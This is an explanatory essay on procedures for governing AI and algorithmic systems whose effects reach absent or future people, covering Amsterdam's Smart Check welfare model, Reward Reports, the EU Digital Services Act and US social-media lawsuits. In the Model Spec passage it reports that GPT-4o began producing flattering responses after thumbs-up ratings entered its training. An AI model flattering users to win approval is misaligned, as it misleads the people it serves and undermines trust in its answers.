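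*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave the public's answers a more direct role by training a model on a "constitution", a written list of principles that drew on public input. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a form of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The students who need to hear about the Pell Grant could lose such a vote, as they do when a developer pools ratings.

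*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on record. In a simulation, the process for revising the constitution worked even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the smaller group who deliberated acted in good faith. A simulation cannot show whether real citizens would trust the process. A chatbot would also still have to give some answer when a user asks about a contested provision.

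AI representatives could also deliberate for people who lack the time. In *Habermolt* (2026), one such system, the representatives' opinions tended to converge. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions they produced on their own began identically, and using a wider variety of language models did not help. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by training each model on one person's choices, but this took hours of each participant's time.

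### Amsterdam's welfare model

Every application for welfare in Amsterdam goes to a caseworker, who can refer it to investigators. They may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

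Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how carefully the city proceeded. Its staff chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, left out gender, nationality and age, and consulted outside experts. They also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The city used fewer variables in response to the council's comments, but the council remained opposed. In March 2022, its members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

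The city went ahead and tested the model for bias, which required it to choose a definition. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated several measures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

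Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It weighted past cases by nationality in training, and the gap in that share between Western and non-Western nationals nearly disappeared. However, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

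Then the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than intended and was little better than caseworkers at finding errors. The bias also reversed: Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

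The consultation failed to settle the dispute because the city was asking how to build a fair model, while the council was asking whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. Testing the model for bias could not resolve the council's question, and the council had no power to make the city act on the council's view. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested a different objective: finding people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

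Stopping the model did not end the unfairness, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model's critics had a good case, but they also needed a plan for the caseworker system it would have replaced.

Researchers use the term "participation washing" for consultations that lend a project respectability without giving participants any influence. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) cite this criticism in *Beyond Predictions*, along with a proposal to give affected people a continuing role in monitoring and auditing systems. The label seems too harsh for Amsterdam, which changed the model after listening. But a continuing role would have helped, because the bias in the pilot appeared more than a year after the council stopped taking part.

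### Who speaks for people not yet born?

Future people cannot object to a decision, even by letter as welfare recipients can, and asking today's users may not be a good substitute. Stray and colleagues observe that individuals' values often concern a shorter period than society's, so a panel of users could easily neglect effects that take decades to appear.

One option is to ask someone to represent future people. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had small groups in a laboratory choose between more money for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. When one member represented the later groups, 60% of groups chose the option that left more for them, compared with 28% of groups without a representative. The stakes were small and the benefits of each option were clear. In a debate about chatbots, someone representing the people of 2080 would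 first have to guess how chatbots will affect them.

Wales has a public office to represent future people. Its Future Generations Commissioner, created by a 2015 law, can review how public bodies consider long-term effects and make recommendations. A public body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, but the commissioner cannot veto its decision. This limit is reasonable because future people cannot dismiss a representative who misjudges their interests. They could not dismiss an AI representative either, and *Habermolt* suggests that adding more AI representatives might produce little variety.

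### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People who disagree about an objective can sometimes agree on an action. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized" in a 1995 article. For example, people may support a law protecting an endangered species because they think the species has a right to exist, could provide medicines, or was made by God. They can pass the law without settling which reason is correct.

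The same approach can avoid a dispute over discount rates. Suppose spending $100 million today would prevent a loss of $3 billion in 100 years. Someone who discounts at 1% a year values that benefit at about $1.1 billion, and someone who uses 3% values it at $156 million. Both support the project, and so does anyone with a rate below about 3.5%. Someone who uses 5.5% values the benefit at $14 million and will still object, so checking a range of rates also shows the rate above which people stop supporting the project.

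Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term risks could cooperate on particular policies while keeping their separate views. For instance, someone concerned about biased hiring software and someone concerned about losing control of advanced AI might both want independent auditors to have access to companies' systems.

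Their paper does not test its argument, and such an alliance could be fragile. Once the auditors have a budget, the allies must decide how much of it to spend on hiring software, which brings back the disagreement they had set aside. Automating a policy can also bring back such a disagreement, as in Coyle's example of emergency lending.

An agreement can also harm people who had no part in making it. A platform, its advertisers and its users might all support a more entertaining feed for different reasons, even if it spreads rumours that harm people outside the agreement.

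### Keeping decisions reversible

If people disagree because they do not know what a system will do, they can agree to find out before committing themselves. Suppose a change to a feed is equally likely to bring a total benefit of 100 or a total harm of 80, and a year of evidence would show which. Waiting for that year would cost 15 of the benefit. If the company launches now but can withdraw the change after a year, the harm is limited to 10:

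| Choice | Value if the change is good | Value if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Study it for a year, then decide | 85 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Launch now, withdraw it if harmful | 100 | −10 | 45 |

Waiting adds 32.5 to the expected value of an irreversible launch, and being able to withdraw the change adds slightly more. Both gains come from the company being able to act on what it learns, and neither depends on it being pessimistic.

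But delay can lose more than it saves. If the system warned hospitals about an epidemic, a year's wait might lose 90 of the 100. Studying it first would have an expected value of 5, so launching immediately would be better, even if the launch could not be reversed. Waiting is also wasteful if it brings no information. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the company will know no more after one year than it does now, and launching then would be worth 2.5 instead of 10.

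Staged release does this by exposing more people only after each stage goes well. Amsterdam first tried Smart Check on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and then on new ones for a few months. The test on old applications missed the reversed bias, but the pilot revealed it before the city had made the model permanent. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. If she is right, staged release can limit how many people are harmed but cannot prevent all harm.

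An expiry date goes further, because the decision lapses unless someone renews it. This helps with Collingridge's dilemma by forcing a review before a system becomes too entrenched to change. But renewal can become routine. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

### Publishing what a system optimises

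A review needs a record of what the system was supposed to do. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a document that developers update throughout a system's life. It states the system's goal and planning horizon, the measurements it optimises, and those its developers only monitor. It also names the stakeholders, explains how people can contest a decision, and lists events that should trigger a review, which might include a measurement crossing a safety limit or an audit request from a group entitled to make one.

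The most useful part is the changelog, which records each change and the reason for it, so later evidence could prove the reason wrong. X's published weights show that the company increased the penalty for "not interested", but not why.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to write an example report. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. The paper presents a framework with examples and does not measure whether writing such reports improves decisions.

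OpenAI's Model Spec is a partial version of a Reward Report. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has revised the spec substantially since 2024 as it learned from users and public feedback. The spec describes how a model should behave, but a Reward Report would also describe what the model's training rewards. That difference mattered when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training and the model began producing flattering responses.

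### Duties under European law

Developers' promises and voluntary reports have little force if a company can drop them when they become inconvenient. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these duties compulsory for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their risks every year, including risks to elections, children, and mental and physical health. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

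The Act covers people who never use a platform, since it concerns risks to society as well as to users. Its main weakness is that companies write their own assessments. A company that has not studied how its feed affects teenagers' sleep can report that it found little evidence of harm, and that report stands unless an auditor or the Commission challenges it.

Companies must also assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024, TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings over the missing assessment, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could act quickly because it only had to show that the assessment was missing, not that the rewards had harmed anyone.

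The Commission's case about TikTok's main app has taken much longer. It opened the case in February 2024 and announced a preliminary finding two years later. A child who joined TikTok at 13 when the case opened was 15 by then. The Commission found that the app's addictive design broke the Act, and objected to its endless scrolling, autoplay videos, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The company can reply to this preliminary finding, which is not a final decision.

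### Proving a slow harm in court

American courts have approached the same problem through individual claims. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Her lawyers focused on the apps' design, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same month, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms. Appeals could change either outcome.

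Individual claims for compensation work poorly for harms that show up mainly in statistics. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would become depressed without an app and 13% do with it. The app is then responsible for 3 in every 13 cases, but nobody can tell which 3. Based on the statistics alone, the chance that a depressed teenager would have stayed well without the app is 23%. If each had to show that this was more likely than not, all 13 would lose and the company would pay nothing for the harm it caused.

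A plaintiff can improve her case with evidence about her own life, as the woman in Los Angeles did, but this gets harder as the years pass and other causes accumulate. A regulator can avoid the difficulty by requiring a company to reduce a risk across all its users. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal research that outsiders would otherwise never see.

Splitting responsibility between two companies is also partly a matter of judgement. Parents, schools and phone makers may all have influenced how much a teenager used an app, and no experiment on her can measure how much each contributed. A jury can still assign percentages of responsibility, but these are not measurements.

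### Absent people and late effects

These procedures can be compared by whether they give weight to people who are absent and whether they respond when late effects appear:

| Procedure | Absent people | Late effects |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | They count only if someone represents them | It responds only if participants keep a role after launch |
| Agreement on actions | They count only if someone present cares about them | New evidence can strengthen the agreement or break it |
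| Reversible decisions | They keep more options but get no say | It responds if someone keeps measuring and has the power to stop |
| Outside duties | Regulators can consider them, while courts mostly hear people who can sue | It responds, though often after years |

Each procedure has a gap that another could fill. A regulator might allow a new feed for two years, provided the company keeps a holdout group and publishes a changelog. A panel that includes non-users could then examine the results and decide whether to renew permission. Amsterdam combined a trial with a panel, but the panel could not stop the trial.

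Such a scheme would be expensive, so it makes sense only for systems that affect many people. It would also favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork more easily than smaller competitors. If an effect takes 30 years to appear, the panel would have to renew permission 14 times before anyone could observe it, relying each time on surrogates that might be wrong.
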